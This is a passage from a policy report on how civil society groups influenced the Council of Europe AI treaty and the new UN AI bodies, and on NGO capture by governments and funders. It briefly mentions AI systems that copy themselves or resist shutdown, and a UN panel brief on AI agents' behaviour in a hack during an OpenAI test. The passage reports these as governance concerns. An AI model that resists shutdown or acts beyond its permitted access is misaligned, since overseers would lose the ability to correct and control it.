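A better explanation is that the United States and the EU each had a limit their negotiators could not cross. Congress had passed no law letting the Biden administration regulate companies' use of AI in general. The administration could accept rules for public authorities and their contractors, but it insisted that states be free to decide how to treat other companies. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign without this freedom, and that talks stalled over the issue at the January 2024 plenary. The Commission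 wanted companies covered by default but eventually gave in, though it did secure the requirement that each state declare its approach.

The two sides swapped positions on national security. EU governments regard security as their own responsibility. They had insisted on exempting it from the EU AI Act and never gave the Commission a mandate to include it in the treaty. Hoxtell reports that the Americans argued for including it, so that governments with poor human rights records could not join while exempting their security services. He bases this on interviews with one government participant and one civil society representative, whose accounts may not capture the whole American position.

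The groups therefore had a powerful ally on each of these demands and still lost both. In the cybercrime negotiations, allied governments could defend safeguards by outvoting their opponents. Here, most governments wanted both the EU and the United States to sign the treaty, so those two could each insist on their own exemption. The United States, like the NGOs, was formally an observer without a vote, but it could withhold a signature that other governments badly wanted.

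The AI Act also made it easier for the EU to compromise. Complying with the Act would satisfy the treaty, so a weak text would not lower protection inside the EU. Germany, France, Spain and several other members cared more about attracting many countries to the treaty than about strict rules. In AlgorithmWatch's *Council of Europe treaty on AI*, NGOs had objected to an EU proposal to "align" the committee's work with the EU's, because the Act regulates products by risk while the treaty was supposed to protect fundamental rights. Verfassungsblog adds that many delegates now came from economic ministries that worked on the Act, and that they were not human rights experts.

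Opening the drafting group to civil society would probably not have saved either demand. The security exemption depended largely on a separate argument among EU governments over the AI Act, so groups would have needed to win that argument in Brussels and national capitals first. To win on companies, they would have needed Congress to act, or enough governments willing to finish the treaty without the United States.

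### How negotiators defend the result

The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, argued that AI rules had to be "binding yet flexible", so that countries with different legal systems could adopt them. When governments adopted the treaty in May 2024, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, called it a standard "supported by states in different continents which share the same values", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI*. A stricter treaty might have attracted only European countries, many of which the AI Act already covers.

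The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention is a precedent for starting with broad principles, and it gradually gained members far beyond Europe. The new treaty can also grow, since its parties may amend or supplement it later.

The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, regretted that the treaty does not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

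The defence depends on countries outside Europe joining. The United States signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump. If he is right, the other governments made their largest concession on companies to a country that will not be bound by the treaty. They could not have known this during the negotiations, but American governments have often signed treaties that the Senate did not approve.

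### Where the treaty stands now

The treaty is not yet in force. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories: 20 countries and the EU. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay are the only ones from outside Europe and its immediate neighbourhood. Only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, so it still needs at least four more.

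Governments' choice of how to apply the treaty to companies gives NGOs another chance to influence how it works. Each government must declare its approach when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. Three declarations were on record in October 2026. Norway promised to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". Groups in the United Kingdom, Canada or Japan could campaign for their governments to follow Norway, which would achieve much of the first demand in those countries without renegotiating the treaty.

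NGOs have no guaranteed place in the Conference of the Parties, the body of government representatives that will oversee the treaty once it is in force. Under Article 23, the parties are to facilitate cooperation with "relevant stakeholders", including through public hearings "where appropriate". The conference must adopt its own rules by consensus within a year, so any party could block generous rights for observers. Within two years of joining, each party must also report on what it has done, but the treaty does not specify whether NGOs may see or respond to these reports.

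The Committee on AI's mandate ended in December 2025. Shortly before then, Hoxtell wrote that a permanent committee was due to replace it and that existing observers would keep their status, although it was unclear how civil society would take part. The EU will probably have the most influence over the conference's rules, because its members are likely to be the largest group among the first to ratify. NGOs that want seats, speaking rights and access to documents therefore have a reason to approach the Commission and EU governments before the conference starts writing its rules.

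## What has civil society changed at the new UN AI bodies?

Civil society groups have been prominent at the new UN bodies on AI, but there is little evidence so far that they changed any decision. Several spoke at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and the head of a non-profit co-chaired its session on safety. The Dialogue's two main co-chairs later listed the areas where participants were starting to agree, but left out red lines, independent testing and incident reporting, which many groups had wanted. The best-documented effect is more modest. The Scientific Panel's first report included statistics that a non-profit seems to have compiled, and a minister used them in a speech.

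### From advisory body to resolution

In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI, with members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, a global fund, an exchange on standards and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. Days later, in the Global Digital Compact, states promised a panel and a dialogue. The 2025 resolution created the panel and a dialogue that meets once a year, but none of the other measures.

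The Panel and the Dialogue would probably exist in some form even if no NGO had asked for them, because many governments had their own reasons to want them. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* quotes a statement that only seven countries, all of them developed, belonged to every major international initiative on AI governance. CFR's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI* explains that many of the states that pushed for the Dialogue valued it for the UN's legitimacy as the one forum where every country can take part.

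NGOs submitted proposals for the Compact. The Simon Institute, a Geneva non-profit that works on long-term risks, held three workshops with delegates, academics, companies and officials. It then proposed that standard-setting bodies work together on interoperable safety standards, which fit together even where national laws differ. The Compact did call for interoperable AI standards that uphold safety, but this is weak evidence of the institute's influence, because the G7 countries and many companies wanted interoperable rules too. The resolution a year later only listed "interoperability and compatibility" of governance approaches as one of seven topics for the Dialogue to discuss.

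Another proposal had no visible effect on the resolution. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) collected 93 suggested principles in an online consultation, let participants vote on them, and condensed them into five. Their common theme was that the people who design, develop and deploy AI have duties to society. The resolution sets terms for two UN bodies and places no duties on developers.

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution in 2025. The exclusion of military AI grew wider over successive drafts, but the drafts don't show who asked for each change. The exclusion closed both bodies to groups that campaign against autonomous weapons. It also left a practical problem for everyone else. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) pointed out that it was unclear how the bodies would treat technology with both civilian and military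 uses.

### Who chose the Panel, and what reaches it

More than 2,600 people applied to the open call for Panel members, which closed on 31 October 2025. Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly approved his list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Six months earlier the United States had let the resolution creating the Panel pass without a vote, but its delegate now called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. NGOs could encourage their own experts to apply, but Guterres and then the Assembly chose the members.

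The Panel's members wrote their preliminary report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). That probably left little time to consult outsiders. But the Panel's job is to synthesise published research, so an organisation can reach it by publishing useful research.

The Panel's figures on the American and Chinese shares of AI computing power, for example, match a dataset that Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, published in 2025. In Geneva, Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, repeated the figures to argue that the countries and companies with the most computing power also have more say over which risks get measured (UN's *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript). This is good evidence that a government found a non-profit's information useful. The example does not meet Betsill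 and Corell's definition of influence, because Epoch AI published the data for anyone to use, and the minister might have made the same argument without it.

The source of the Panel's ideas is harder to trace. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, told the Dialogue that the Panel had mentioned the "liar's dividend", in which people dismiss real events by claiming AI faked them. WITNESS has warned about this for years, but two American law professors coined the term, and the Panel could have found it in the academic literature.

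The International AI Safety Report offers a second route. Yoshua Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the Panel. The report focuses on the risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems, and its lead writer told the Dialogue that it and the Panel's report complement each other. A safety organisation whose research appears in one may therefore have a better chance of reaching the other. The Panel has also begun to publish thematic briefs, according to the Center on International Cooperation, so outside researchers no longer have to wait for the annual report.

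### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. The three legal scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! put attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, and EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* gives a similar figure. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 other organisations. The higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend.

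Anyone could answer the UN's written consultation beforehand, in up to 300 words per question. An announcer at the opening ceremony seems to have said there were about 1,600 contributions, but the figure is garbled in the automatic transcript (UN, *Setting the Scene*). Some groups had reorganised to take part. The Global Digital Rights Coalition, which had worked on another UN digital process, broadened its remit in early 2026 to cover the new AI bodies (Global Digital Rights Coalition, 2026).

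The submissions asked for very different things. In its *GSA Written submission to the UNGD* (2026), Global South Alliance wanted a shared understanding of how to implement moratoria on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* warned that a few companies control the computing power, data and models that everyone else depends on. The think tank CFG used its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* to describe its work helping policymakers judge how much autonomy AI systems should have. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, wanted companies to take part on an equal footing with governments. The Future of Life Institute also wrote directly to delegations, offering a summary of recent advances in AI capabilities (*AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026).

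None of this could change the agenda much. The four thematic clusters just grouped the seven topics that the Assembly had already listed, although the United Nations described the themes as the product of a global consultation. A senior official from the UN Environment Programme, opening one of the discussions, pointed out that the discussion's long title did not mention the environment and said she hoped the next Dialogue's agenda would (United Nations, automatic transcript).

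NGOs had more success in getting onto the programme. APC, a network of digital rights groups, gave a keynote in the multistakeholder plenary. A government and an outside organisation co-chaired each thematic discussion, though the outside organisation could be a business. For example, the co-founder of Yellow.ai, an AI company, co-chaired the discussion on opportunities with a minister from Gabon.

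In Global Partners Digital's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance Joint Submission* (2026), six digital rights groups asked for direct exchanges between governments and other participants instead of one-way speeches. Afterwards, five civil society coalitions complained that opportunities for direct engagement remained limited. They also found that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented, and asked the organisers to tell speakers clearly when they were on the list.

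### The safety session

Bogantes Zamora co-chaired the session on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" with Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies. Finlay used her opening speech to propose three actions for the coming year:

- strengthen independent evidence on safety, partly by linking the Panel to national AI safety institutes;
- get companies to disclose more, and have third parties evaluate and verify what they disclose;
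- agree on a baseline of good practice, so that each Dialogue can measure progress against it.

For the most severe risks, she wanted precautionary action based on independent experts' advice.

After a first panel discussion, the organisers alternated between speakers from governments and everyone else. Speakers had signed up in advance on the UN's website, and their microphones were cut off when their time ran out. Of the 21 who took the floor, ten spoke for governments, and the other eleven included Ernst & Young, the UN's postal agency, an electrical standards body and a cable manufacturer. WITNESS was the only human rights organisation among them, although Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, spoke on a panel. This mix of speakers supports the Global South Alliance's earlier request that the UN distinguish civil society from other "non-state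 stakeholders" because they do not have equal power.

Civil society presented differing views of safety. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report called keeping more powerful AI agents under human control "an urgent and persistent problem". Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, warned that agents could cause severe harm before anyone could intervene. Gregory argued that the most widespread harm was already here, because people can no longer tell what is real, even though the word "safe" instinctively makes them think of catastrophic risk.

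Several governments supported two measures that safety groups want, so NGOs seeking either one already had allies among governments. Costa Rica proposed making countries' incident reports compatible before the 2027 Dialogue, and Latvia also wanted minimum compatibility. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates noted that there is no shared system for reporting incidents, so regulators elsewhere may never learn from a failure in one country. France said governments must work together on independent evaluation of models before release.

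A researcher at an Indian centre for responsible AI had planned to speak about incident reporting too, but she could not get a visa at such short notice, so a colleague read out her statement.

### What the co-chairs wrote

The Dialogue's main co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to NYU CIC's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). On 31 July, the five coalitions had set out what they wanted the summary to include in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The table compares their requests and some made by speakers in Geneva with the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence", as reproduced by the UN Innovation Network. Much of the summary describes the discussions, so the co-chairs could mention a proposal there without treating it as common ground.

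| Request | Who made it | Wording in the areas of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| A "precautionary approach" as the baseline for AI | Five coalitions | None; AI's opportunities should be "weighed against its risks" |
| Prohibitions or moratoria on unacceptable uses | Five coalitions, Global South Alliance | None |
| Human rights assessments before harm occurs | Five coalitions | Human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle" |
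| Third-party evaluation and verification | Finlay, WITNESS, France | None |
| Compatible incident reporting | Five coalitions, Costa Rica, Latvia | None; "interoperable approaches" in general |
| A working group on authentic content | WITNESS, five coalitions | None |
| Protection of children | Guterres, France, Finlay | "protecting children from AI-related harms" |
| A continuing role for non-governmental participants | Nearly everyone | "multistakeholder engagement" |

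The word "safety" does not appear in any of the four areas of convergence, although safe AI was the subject of one of the four thematic discussions. The areas also omit prohibitions. The coalitions pointed out that a General Assembly resolution had already addressed these in 2024. In that resolution, adopted without a vote, states called for an end to the use of AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The areas of convergence are weaker on this point than what governments had accepted two years before.

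The coalitions' own list of prohibitions covered catastrophic misuse but not loss of control, such as systems that copy themselves or resist being shut down. Global Partners Digital (2026) had similarly argued before the Dialogue for red lines based on human rights law, with examples such as mass surveillance and predictive policing. The largest coalitions had not demanded rules on loss of control, so the co-chairs did not reject a united civil society demand for them.

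Child protection is the only item in the areas of convergence that addresses a specific harm, and NGOs can claim little credit for it because it would almost certainly have been included without them. Guterres had made it a priority in his opening speech. The G7 countries had also agreed on measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material before the Dialogue, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

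Similar wording is not good evidence of influence either. The co-chairs wrote that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone", and Finlay had told the safety session that no single country, government, non-profit or research institution could define safe AI. But another speaker had said much the same the day before, as had an announcer at the opening ceremony. By the same reasoning, CCIA could claim credit for the co-chairs' call for "complementarity among existing initiatives", because it wanted the Dialogue to complement other work. But Australia and Japan had also asked the UN to build on what already existed.

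WITNESS appears to have persuaded its NGO allies to back one of its proposals, but there is no sign yet that it has persuaded a government. On 7 July, Gregory asked governments to set up a working group, open to participants from outside government, to look at how to authenticate content and protect reliable information before the New York meeting. The coalitions' report of 31 July made the same request in almost the same words, and added that civil society should be at the group's centre. The co-chairs did not include the proposal in the areas of convergence.

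This counts as low influence on Betsill and Corell's scale, because civil society groups tried to shape the agenda and the summary, but no change in either can clearly be traced to them. Finlay's role is the best argument for a higher score, since she decided which proposals opened the safety session. Yet two weeks after the summary appeared, she and Bogantes Zamora were still arguing for incident reporting, published safety protocols and independent testing before release, in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026). That same day, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued their own call for testing and incident reporting, outside the Dialogue.

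Disagreement among governments explains these results better than lack of access does. Guterres himself had asked the Dialogue for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify them, and those are missing from the areas of convergence too. States did not negotiate the summary, but the co-chairs had worked carefully to keep the support of all of them, and acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* adds that participants raised corporate responsibility and government misuse but seldom said who was responsible, and that domestic surveillance was largely missing from the discussion.

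### Rights, access and the governments in between

The sharpest disagreement in Geneva was between governments that invoked human rights and those that emphasised access to technology. The legal scholars who described this split found no mention of human rights in the statements of Türkiye, Japan, the Group of 77 and China, or a group of countries promoting AI capacity-building.

The divide looks less firm in the safety session. Brazil, Bangladesh and Pakistan all belong to the Group of 77, and all three said that AI governance should uphold human rights. The bloc may have been silent on rights because its members could not agree on a common position. NGOs that want stronger language on rights may therefore do better by approaching such governments individually.

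Some civil society groups from developing countries also combine the two agendas. The Global Digital Justice Forum asked the Dialogue to adopt the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which in climate law means that all states share a problem but richer ones must do more about it. The Forum argued that the digital economy has done long-term harm to the South that needs redress.

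The two sides may find it easiest to agree on safety testing. Pakistan complained that a few states and companies set the standards for trustworthy AI, and that developing countries would have to accept assurances they could not check. "A nation cannot trust what it cannot assess," its delegate said. Pakistan wanted shared tools and pooled expertise so that more countries could evaluate AI systems for themselves. Helping developing countries test advanced models would give safety groups more independent testing and address the demand for access. A proposal to do this fits the co-chairs' second area of convergence, on gaps in technical and institutional capacity, better than a proposal for red lines.

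### Who decides what before New York

On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed two new co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. They have until the second Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027, to organise the meeting and the government consultations on "common understandings". Different people hold the decisions that matter to civil society:

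| Open decision | Who holds it | What groups or their allies have asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Themes of the second Dialogue | The new co-chairs, within the Assembly's list of topics | Name AI's environmental footprint |
| Content of the common understandings | Governments | A shared safety baseline built from existing frameworks |
| How the Panel's evidence reaches the consultations | Mainly the new co-chairs | A formal channel before May |
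| Content of the next annual report | The Panel's members | Better evidence from developing countries |
| Speakers and format | The new co-chairs and the UN secretariat | More civil society speakers, and two weeks' notice of changes to panels |
| Travel money | Governments and other donors | A trust fund like the one for the UN's climate science panel |
| Visas for New York | The United States | Help from the secretariat, especially for groups from the Global South |
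| Whether the two bodies continue | The General Assembly, from September 2027 | Stronger links between the Dialogue and the AI summits |

The common understandings are the most valuable target, but also the hardest to influence. The consultations on them are for governments, so organisations cannot count on attending. Before the Geneva meeting, the first co-chairs also consulted widely online and in several regions, and the coalitions have asked the new co-chairs to continue this. These wider consultations and friendly delegations are probably the best ways to get a proposal to governments before they start bargaining.

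Moving the Dialogue to New York may also make attending harder. The United States, which voted against appointing the Panel, will decide who gets a visa. The Indian researcher's experience in Geneva suggests that some speakers will miss the meeting unless the organisers confirm their places much earlier.

Incident reporting is the safety proposal most likely to make progress. Costa Rica and Latvia have asked for compatible rules, and the G7 has discussed sharing incidents. The AI Governance for Humanity Lab, a UN-linked research group, has proposed shared incident reporting and crisis protocols, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Because so many governments and officials already support the idea, an NGO would struggle to show that it had brought about a general commitment. It would have a stronger claim if it changed a detail that nobody else was pursuing.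 Buolamwini, for example, wanted incident reports to record who had been harmed as well as which model was involved, so that those people could later get a remedy. No government that spoke in the safety session asked for that.

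## When does participation turn into capture?

Participation turns into capture when an organisation serves a company, government or funder instead of the interest it claims to represent. At the UN, the clearest evidence concerns groups with close ties to governments. These groups have multiplied at its human rights bodies. In AI, people who invested in the leading companies also fund prominent safety groups, and several members of the UN's Scientific Panel work for technology firms. There is little public evidence that these ties have changed anyone's position, but the Panel has not published the information outsiders would need to check this.

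### Four routes to capture, and how to spot them

Companies can work through associations that the UN counts as NGOs. A trade association that openly lobbies for its members isn't captured, because it represents the people it claims to represent. It becomes misleading when delegates mistake it for an independent group. Delegates can judge its independence by who employs the people it sends. In November 2025 the International Emissions Trading Association brought 60 people to COP30, the UN climate conference in Brazil, including representatives of ExxonMobil, BP and TotalEnergies, according to Impakter's *Fossil Fuel Lobbyists Make Up One in 25 Attendees at COP30*. Independent groups may also have reasons to work with companies. NGOs with more for-profit ties rated their own influence at the UN slightly higher, though the result was unstable.

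Governments can also create NGOs or take control of existing ones. Such a group typically has officials among its leaders and never contradicts the government on anything that matters.

Funders can set an organisation's priorities. The best evidence that they have done so is a contract that limits what the organisation may publish, or a change in its work after a grant, such as dropping a campaign. A list of donors doesn't show this, because funders mostly choose groups that already agree with them.

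Finally, insiders may soften their demands to keep their access. They have a reason to do so wherever a single government can exclude them, as in the cyber security talks. The sign is that a group's demands shrink as its access grows, while similar groups without access keep asking for more. This is the hardest kind of capture to prove, because a group may also drop a demand it thinks it can't win. Access doesn't always have this effect. Stop Killer Robots still demands a binding treaty after more than a decade at the autonomous weapons talks.

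### NGOs that governments run

Diplomats in Geneva call government-organised NGOs "GONGOs". ISHR (2025) names India, Pakistan, Cuba, Sri Lanka, Iran, Israel and China among the countries whose GONGOs attend the UN Human Rights Council. It proposes judging each group by two criteria: whether a state effectively controls the group through money, law, administration or politics, and whether the group consistently promotes that state's positions and avoids criticising them.

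Researchers have counted the Chinese groups most carefully. By April 2025, 106 organisations with headquarters in China had consultative status at the UN, and half of them had obtained it since 2018. The counts of how many are close to the state differ a good deal:

| Count | Groups examined | Judged close to the state | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, 2015, cited by ISHR | 47 | At least 34 | A ministry or party body oversees the group, or a current or retired official leads it |
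| ISHR, 2025 | 106 | Nearly all | Officials in the leadership, formal affiliation, or party control written into the group's statutes |
| ICIJ | 106, including groups from Taiwan | 59 | Close connections to the government or Communist Party |

ICIJ's *At the U.N., China is deploying a growing army of puppet organizations*, from a network of investigative journalists, adds that people with government or party roles lead 46 of the groups and ten get more than half their funding from the Chinese state. Even the lower figure is more than half, and ISHR's is higher partly because its test is broader. The Chinese government regulates all registered groups heavily, so a commitment to the party in a group's statutes may show that the group had little choice rather than that officials direct its work at the UN.

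One of the most active groups is the China Society for Human Rights Studies, whose president used to govern Tibet. In March 2020 it co-sponsored an exhibition at the UN in Geneva that included a video attacking the work of an independent group, Chinese Human Rights Defenders. GONGOs can also intimidate people just by attending. An interviewee told ICIJ that nobody knows who is recording or filming.

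Agreeing with a government is weaker evidence of capture than being run by one. In *UPR Stakeholders’ Submissions Flooded with PRC-Sympathetic Reports*, CECC, a US government commission on China, studied submissions to the UN's review of China's human rights record. It cautions that a favourable submission does not prove the government organised the group behind it, and notes that some of these submissions contain useful analysis. Many of them together can still distort the picture.

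The UN has few ways to respond. Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, then its human rights chief, said in 2015 that the Council could not keep out groups with official status. The Committee on NGOs asks applicants about their funding, but its members are governments, some of which benefit from these groups.

### The tobacco treaty's safeguard

The strictest known protection against corporate capture is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Governments adopted the treaty in 2003, and it now has more than 180 parties. The article requires parties to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law.

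In 2008 the parties agreed on guidelines for applying it. These start from the premise that the industry's interests fundamentally conflict with public health. They recommend that governments:

- meet tobacco companies only when they need to in order to regulate them, and do so openly;
- refuse partnerships, voluntary codes and draft laws from the industry;
- keep the industry's employees off the bodies that make tobacco policy, and off national delegations to the treaty's meetings;
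- make companies report their production, revenue, marketing, lobbying and political contributions;
- regulate the industry's charitable activities and give it no special privileges;
- apply the same rules to tobacco companies that the state owns.

The article is binding, but the WHO FCTC text only encourages parties to follow the guidelines as far as national law allows.

NGOs, notably the Framework Convention Alliance (a coalition of health groups) and Infact (now Corporate Accountability), campaigned for this protection during the negotiations. They had unusually strong evidence because lawsuits in the United States had forced tobacco companies to release internal documents. In 2000, an inquiry for the WHO used these documents to show that companies had spent years undermining the WHO's work, partly through outside organisations that hid their ties to the industry. The inquiry gave governments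 their own reason to act, so the NGOs probably strengthened the article more than they made it possible.

They have since helped to police it. Corporate Accountability (2015) mapped national measures and judged Kosovo's law the most extensive. A handbook from GGTC (2025), a group that monitors the industry, compares how Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom regulate officials' contact with tobacco companies, including which officials the rules cover and what they must disclose. GGTC also publishes an index that scores how well governments resist interference.

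The treaty's members have applied the principle to funding too. In 2014 they refused observer status to Interpol, the international police organisation, which had accepted €15 million from Philip Morris International. They did not need to show that the money had changed Interpol's advice. A rule that doesn't require such proof is easy to apply, but it can exclude an organisation that has done nothing wrong.

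Governments have applied Article 5.3 unevenly. Mary Assunta reported to the treaty's secretariat in *Good country practices in the implementation of WHO FCTC Article 5.3* (2018) that many had adopted protective measures, but many still called interference the biggest obstacle to tobacco control. A WHO synthesis (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from six interviews with advocates and calls for binding rules across whole governments. *Advancing whole-of-government approaches to tobacco control* (Barry, Abdullah and colleagues, 2022) describes coordination between departments as a defining challenge in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India and Uganda. For example, a health ministry may refuse to meet a cigarette company that the ministry of industry wants to attract.

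These studies provide more evidence on whether governments follow the guidelines than on whether companies lose influence. For example, *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making*, by Fooks, Smith and colleagues, measured the strength of implementation. Smoking has declined in many countries since the treaty took effect, but taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws would explain much of that. Article 5.3 may have helped governments pass such laws, and researchers would need to isolate that effect.

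### Disclosure at the climate talks

The UN climate talks admit the fossil fuel industry, which they would exclude if they followed the approach used in tobacco control. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, counts more than 1,600 fossil fuel lobbyists at COP30 and says the talks still have no formal conflict-of-interest policy for the industry. Adopting one would be difficult because the talks work by consensus and several participating governments depend on oil.

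The climate talks rely on disclosure instead. Since 2023, participants have had to state their affiliation. For COP30, the UN climate secretariat also asked people outside government to disclose publicly who was paying for them to attend, and to confirm that their objectives matched those of the climate treaties. Participants could refuse to name their funders, but the secretariat would publish the refusal. The Independent reported that the rules made funding disclosure compulsory, while Global Witness' *COP Lobbyists Disclosure Requirements a Huge Win for People Over Polluters* called both the disclosure and the confirmation optional.

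Campaigners can reasonably claim some credit for these rules. Kick Big Polluters Out, the coalition that counts the lobbyists, attributes them to sustained pressure from civil society. The coalition has an interest in saying so, but the secretariat, which has less reason to credit campaigners, says it consulted civil society on its transparency measures.

The rules have a large gap because they do not cover people who attend on government badges. Impakter, citing the coalition, reports that at least 599 lobbyists, more than a third of the total, had "party overflow" badges, which governments can give to people outside their main delegation. The coalition also found 164 lobbyists on government badges. Transparency International's *Transparency concerns at COP30* found that the affiliations of over half the delegates remained unclear. Under the tobacco guidelines, by contrast, governments should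 keep the industry out of their own delegations.

### What the Scientific Panel has to disclose

The Scientific Panel's rules are closer to those of the climate talks than to Article 5.3. During the 2025 negotiations, one draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, while the next United Nations draft required it. The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), kept the requirement and extended it beyond appointment. Under the resolution, donations to the Panel should also be public.

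The resolution does not require the Panel to publish its members' disclosures, and does not specify what should happen when a member has a conflict of interest. Tony Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and left the Panel's leaders to write its procedures. Governments broadly agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies, but disagreed over how independent it should be of governments.

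Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists them at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The Assembly allows at most two members per affiliation, but this does not limit the industry as a whole, since 20 companies could in theory fill all 40 seats. Conflicts of interest can also involve governments. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, Ukraine expressed "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee because of his ties to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Panel's page lists that member, Andrei Neznamov, as a managing director at Sberbank.

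*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticises the lack of published declarations. The United Nations report names the Panel's donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which eBay's founder set up, but does not give amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture. Their own case shows why assuming capture would be a mistake, since Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, has also received Omidyar money.

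*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. One tie is through LawZero, a non-profit that the Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio helps lead. Its early donors included Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Tallinn and Eric Schmidt both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Another early donor, Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a non-profit.

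These ties are a good reason for disclosure, but readers cannot use them to predict what the Panel will conclude. Bengio has publicly warned of catastrophic harm, and the Panel devoted its first thematic brief to the Hugging Face hack during OpenAI's test, even though investors in AI companies might want the Panel to play down the dangers.

Critics also disagree with how that brief treated the companies. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the brief presented poor corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model, and favoured technical fixes over making companies liable. But the paper also reports that the brief attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" and discussed civil liability. The brief's emphasis could reflect industry influence, the donors' interest in loss of control,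 or the members' own view of what is most important. Outsiders could begin to tell these explanations apart if the Panel published how it chose the topic and which members disagreed.

### Company lobbying and the money behind AI campaigns

AI companies rarely need to work through NGOs, because governments invite them directly. Brookings notes that the G7 leaders included AI executives in their meeting in Évian, France, in the summer of 2026. Common Dreams reports that the UN's telecommunications agency planned the first meeting of an AI commission for 8 July, the day after the Global Dialogue ended in the same city. The chief executive of Salesforce co-chairs the commission with Rwanda's president, and its members include the head of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic.

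Records from the EU AI Act show what companies asked for, which a seat on a commission does not. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves. The final law gave such models separate obligations, which the company would have preferred to automatic high-risk status. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied along similar lines, and some governments also wanted lighter rules. In the Council of Europe's treaty talks, business groups hardly needed to lobby.

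The groups that campaign for stricter AI rules also receive money with links to the industry:

- **The Future of Life Institute** received $10 million in 2015 from Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI. Tallinn is one of its founders. Its largest known gift, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency.
- **The Partnership on AI**, whose head co-chaired the Dialogue's safety session, takes money from corporate members.
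- **The Global Network Initiative**, which published the civil society coalitions' report on the Dialogue, includes Google, Meta and Microsoft among its members and charges them fees.
- **Access Now**, a digital rights group, has accepted sponsorship from Google and Microsoft for its annual conference, RightsCon.

These groups have still taken positions that their funders might dislike. For example, the Future of Life Institute called for criminal liability for executives, and the head of the Partnership on AI demanded outside evaluation. But asking for regulation does not prove independence, because a strict rule can help one company by hurting its rivals.

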